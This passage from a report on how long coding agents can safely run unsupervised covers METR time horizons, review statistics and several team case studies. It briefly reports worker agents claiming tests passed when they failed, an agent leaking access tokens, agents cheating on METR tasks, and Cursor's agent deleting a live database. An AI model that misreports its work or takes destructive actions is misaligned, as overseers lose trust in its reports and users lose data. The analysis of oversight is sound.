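HumanLayer, which makes tools for working with coding agents, got a much worse result. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* reports that the company ran a lightly supervised "software factory" for three or four months. Its founder, Dex Horthy, says the team deliberately left questionable code in to see whether the agents could recover from it.

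HumanLayer's program grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, with four processes that exchanged messages through several mechanisms. Horthy calls its central logic an "insanely complicated state machine". HumanLayer eventually archived the entire codebase.

OpenAI's product was at least 25 times as large as HumanLayer's, so size alone doesn't explain HumanLayer's failure. In both projects, agents copied bad patterns from existing code. OpenAI's team kept removing those patterns, while HumanLayer left them in as part of the experiment. Regular clean-up is a plausible reason for the different outcomes. But the teams also had different products and resources, and Horthy judged the result by whether people could still maintain the code, while Lopopolo mainly describes output and use.

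HumanLayer's evidence is Horthy's description of the code, with no count of bugs or failed changes. He also has a commercial interest, since his company sells software to teams that want to keep control of agent-written code.

Horthy has tested newer models on part of SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents extend their own code as requirements arrive. Across six problems, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed every test at 10 of the 30 checkpoints, and two runs of Kimi K3 did so at 8 and 7. These results look better than the 14.8% that Orlanski and colleagues reported for their best model, but Horthy acknowledges that the subset is too small for a firm comparison. Every model's code still accumulated defects as the problems went on.

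### Eight repositories and one person who merges

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a setup that runs unsupervised until it is time to merge. Five times a day, a home computer starts a Claude Code session that works on eight repositories, including a blog, several small sites and three web applications with databases. The main agent first repairs any repository whose main code is failing its tests. It then works on pull requests that failed CI, answers Holloran's review comments and starts on open issues.

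Each task goes to a separate worker agent. Before a worker can open a pull request, it must run the project's checks and send its change to another model session, which sees only the change. The worker keeps fixing problems until the reviewer reports none.

Holloran personally merges every pull request. The agents use an account that can't approve or merge pull requests, and they ask for a review only after every CI check has passed. Each pull request lists the checks, the number of review rounds and any findings the worker agent skipped, with its reasons. Holloran reads the skipped findings first.

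In one November run, the agents opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If that took three hours, each got less than six minutes of review on average. So the agents did most of the checking, even though a person approved every merge. The 92% acceptance rate comes from one unusually productive run and is weak evidence of how many changes were correct. Holloran doesn't report how many later needed repair.

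Holloran's main agent writes a note whenever something breaks in an interesting way, and after five months it had written 98. Some of the notes correct earlier ones, including two rules about which test failures were safe to ignore. Workers reported that their tests had passed when the tests failed in CI, sign-ins failed without any error message, and access tokens ended up in session transcripts. Holloran kept changing the rules in response, so the November run used a different setup from the one that started in the summer.

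### Why few reverts can coexist with many faults

A faulty change counts as a revert only if someone notices the fault and the team undoes the change. Either can happen less often while the code stays just as faulty. The figures below are invented to show how far reverts could fall this way.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 50 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
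| Faults that someone notices | 30 | 40 |
| Changes the team reverts | 15 | 18 |
| Revert rate | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Faults that nobody notices | 20 | 60 |

The revert rate could fall by 40%, as it did at Anthropic, even if agents wrote code no better than before and three times as many faults went unnoticed. Nothing suggests that this happened to Claude Code, but a revert rate can't rule it out.

People may notice a smaller share of faults when they read less of the code and have more changes to watch. Teams also have less reason to revert a change when they can fix the problem quickly in another way. The Claude Code team can switch off a feature or repair it with a further change, and neither is necessarily recorded as a revert. At the company that doubled its pull requests, bug fixes rose but the revert rate didn't. In the web shop, three later features depend on the export function, so the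 maintainer would almost certainly repair the function rather than revert the original change.

Some faults also take weeks to surface. In *Claude Code's Six-Week Silent Regression and CI Review*, Eddie Wang describes how three changes made Claude Code's answers worse between 4 March and 20 April 2026. Users complained for weeks before Anthropic confirmed the problem. The model hadn't changed, and all three faults were in the harness, the software that the team's review process is meant to protect. The faults came before the period covered by the favourable figures, but a revert count taken in mid-March could have missed them.

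This delay can also distort comparisons between months, because changes from September have had less time to cause trouble than changes from June. Counting reverts over the same period after each merge, such as 30 days, avoids this. A fairer measure would also include bug fixes, disabled features and incidents, and would trace each one to the change that caused it.

### Why changes approved by models look safer

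A team that sends only risky changes to people can't judge its reviewers by comparing those changes with the rest, because the two groups differed in risk before review. For example, a classifier might let models alone approve 800 low-risk changes and send 200 riskier ones to people as well.

| | Approved by models alone | Approved by people too |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 800 | 200 |
| Faulty before review | 8 (1%) | 20 (10%) |
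| Faults caught in review | 4 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
| Faults left after review | 4 | 4 |
| Share still faulty | 0.5% | 2% |

Review with people caught a larger share of the faults than models alone did, even though the changes that people approved are four times as likely to be faulty as those that models alone approved. If models alone had reviewed the 200 risky changes and again caught half the faults, 10 would have remained instead of 4. A manager who saw only the last row might miss this and conclude that human review adds nothing.

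A similar problem affects how the Claude Code team chose where to drop human review. Suppose its automated reviewer catches 80% of issues in every group of files. In a group with only five known issues, it would catch all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the team stopped human review in the groups with perfect records, it would be selecting partly for luck, and the reviewer would go on to miss a fifth of the issues there. To be 95% confident that a reviewer misses fewer than one issue in twenty, a team would need to see it catch about 59 issues in a row.

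The record covers only issues that somebody found. Once people stop reading a group of files, they no longer discover what the automated reviewer misses. When a change causes an incident, the Claude Code team adds that change to its reviewer's tests. This helps, but the tests leave out faults that never cause an incident.

A team could get better evidence by having a person review a random sample of its low-risk changes anyway. If careful reviewers found no faults in 50 of these changes, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 6%. If they found none in 300, the upper limit would be about 1%. A team that merges thousands of changes a month can collect 300 reviews quickly, but the web shop's maintainer, checking five extra changes a month, would need five years.

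## How long, and on what work, can an agent be left alone?

A team can review a random sample of merged changes to estimate how often its agents' past work was faulty, but a maintainer about to start an overnight run needs a forecast. People most often quote the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's best result for a public model in November 2026 was 27 hours, but this doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for that long.

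### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which METR first applied to tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

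The horizon therefore measures how hard a task is. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person 27 hours might take an agent only a few. METR also advises treating the human times as those of a new hire or freelancer, because the professionals had never seen the projects before.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

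The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's analysis, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take on the tasks, if it were as large as the typical difference between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Estimates are especially uncertain near the limit of what a set of tasks can measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's older tasks, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

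### From one success in two to nineteen in twenty

An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. METR also calculates 80% horizons, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortened the horizon by a factor of 5.5.

On METR's curve, the odds of success are (*H*/*t*)^*k*, where *H* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task and *k* sets how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons give a *k* of about 0.81. The table extends the curve to higher success rates and applies the same *k* to a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Only the first row and GPT-5's 80% horizon are METR's estimates.

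| Chance of success | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 27 h |
| 80% | 25 min | 4.9 h |
| 90% | 9 min | 1.8 h |
| 95% | 4 min | 44 min |
| 99% | 30 s | 6 min |

The estimate of about five hours at 80% is the most plausible of these extrapolations, because METR found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates. The lower rows are rough, partly because METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that the curve has the wrong shape for short tasks. For AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30. A maintainer who splits a half-hour task into three-minute pieces may therefore gain little reliability on each piece.

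Failures also cluster in particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps only with the mixed group, and without a check, the maintainer can't tell which group a task is in.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers real work that the company's researchers gave to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

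Agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that serves finished models to users.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the improvement could come from stronger models or from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgement.

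If a curve like METR's fits these tasks too, the October rates correspond to a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Naam's figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) imply similar 80% horizons of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 inside Google. He concludes that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do on real work.

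The gap is probably smaller than it looks. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that takes one of them two hours might take a newcomer a day. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, and Naam addresses this objection. But a maintainer's requests are more like OpenAI's tasks than METR's, because they depend on an existing codebase and are often vague. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running a scoring program, so the shorter horizons are the safer guide for a web shop.

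### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark around that kind of judgement. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" Each task gives the agent one difficult issue from an open-source project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 grades the result using hidden tests and criteria written by maintainers. The criteria cover correct behaviour, regressions, a clean build, style and the project's own conventions.

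Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison that Anthropic published in November. That score is compatible with a 27-hour horizon because the two measure different things.

| Measure | Who or what checks | What counts as done | Does later work depend on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A scoring program, plus people who look for cheating | The result passes the scoring program | No, each task is self-contained |
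| OpenAI's completion rate | OpenAI, by its own estimate | The agent finished real work and nobody stepped in | Probably, but the rate covers each task separately |
| FrontierCode | Hidden tests and maintainers' criteria | The change is good enough to merge | No, each task is a single issue |

An agent can pass METR's scoring with code that a maintainer would reject for ignoring the project's conventions. It can also write a change that deserves merging and still fail a later request. None of the three measures captures how mistakes build up. This buildup is how BOBA-Bench's agents could complete 95% of single requests but only half of the chains of requests.

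Agents do worse still on tasks that a program can't grade. METR also had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). An earlier round of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, ended with the verdict "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026).

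### Work that tolerates absence

A 50% success rate is acceptable if a reliable check rejects every failure. The maintainer then finds finished work on half the mornings and has only wasted some money on computing on the others. Without the check, half of what the maintainer merges is wrong. An outside test that can recognise a correct result therefore matters more than the agent's horizon.

An agent's mistakes also have to be reversible. Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds, so an agent that can do permanent damage isn't safe to leave alone even briefly. Isolation helps because a mistake on a separate branch, with made-up data, affects nobody until someone merges it. An agent that shares files with other teams can harm their work long before anyone reviews its changes.

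Success rates alone don't show how much harm an agent's mistakes do. If an agent monitors training runs and can only send alerts, a false alarm does little harm, but missing a failed run can waste a lot of computing time. The 79% success rate doesn't show how many failures were of each kind.

The remaining feature is whether other work builds on the result, which the maintainer can use to estimate how long it is worth leaving the agent alone. Suppose 5% of requests introduce a mistake, and the maintainer spends 20 minutes redoing each later request built on it. A check takes 10 minutes and always finds the mistake.

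| Check after | Average cost per request, in checks and rework |
|---|---|
| Every request | 10 minutes |
| Every 5 requests | 4 minutes |
| Every 20 requests | 8 minutes |

The best interval between checks is roughly √(2*c*/*pr*) requests, where *c* is the effort of a check, *p* is the chance of a mistake and *r* is the effort of redoing a request. Here that is between four and five requests. If a better model cuts the mistake rate to 1%, the best interval only doubles, to ten, because a longer interval also puts more work at risk. This limit doesn't apply to unrelated requests, because a mistake in one leaves the others intact. The formula leaves out permanent damage, such as a leak of customers' orders.

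Here is how the four features apply to three jobs in the web shop:

| | Make order search respond in under 800 milliseconds | Build the Export button and three features that reuse it | Move all live orders to a new database table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check it? | Yes, with a timer and a comparison of old and new results for several customers | Only if the tests include several customers | Yes, on a copy, by comparing every order before and after |
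| Can the maintainer undo it? | Yes | The code, but not a leak | Not reliably, once new orders arrive |
| Is it isolated? | Yes, on a branch | Yes, until the merge | No, the whole shop uses the table |
| Does other work build on it? | No | Yes, three features | Yes, nearly everything |
| How long can the agent work alone? | Overnight | Until the button is finished | As long as it likes on the copy, and not at all on the live data |

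The search job suits an overnight run even if the agent has only a 50% chance of success. The Export button is a much easier job, but it needs checking sooner because three features depend on it.

The database job shows that a maintainer can often split risky work between an agent and a person. The agent can write the script, run it on a copy of the data and fix whatever fails, then wait for a person to run it on the live data. The Rundown AI relays a similar case from Anthropic, in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline by itself, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

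### Will stronger models make checks unnecessary?

The case for dropping checks rests mostly on how quickly agents are becoming able to complete longer tasks. If the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months, and their success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does, they would succeed 80% of the time on today's 27-hour tasks in about nine months, and 95% of the time in about 19. Anthropic has already removed parts of its harness that newer models no longer needed.

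People who bet against the trend have often been wrong. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had more than doubled its predecessor's horizon of about five hours, she called that guess much too conservative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that AI will probably be good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human ones. They don't discuss code review, but a company that made that choice would have few people left to review code.

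The opposing argument is that people give stronger models harder work. Suppose a team delegated 100 tasks of about three hours in March and 100 of about six hours in October. At OpenAI's rates, failures would fall from 77 to 65, but the failed tasks would represent about 390 hours of human work instead of 230. Each failure would also take longer to find, because there would be more code to read.

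OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results by an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day. The Rundown AI reports that a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. Earlier models couldn't have made this mistake because they couldn't do research mathematics. Few people are qualified to find such an error.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify answers and developers can train models on them. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

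The two views are compatible, because the trend argument is about a fixed task and the opposing one is about what people delegate next. A maintainer who keeps giving new models the same kind of task should need fewer checks each year, and can confirm this by recording how many mistakes each check finds. If the maintainer instead uses every improvement to delegate longer jobs, they will probably need as many checks as before, and more skill to do them. Even on a fixed task, though, a stronger model can't look up a rule that nobody has written down.
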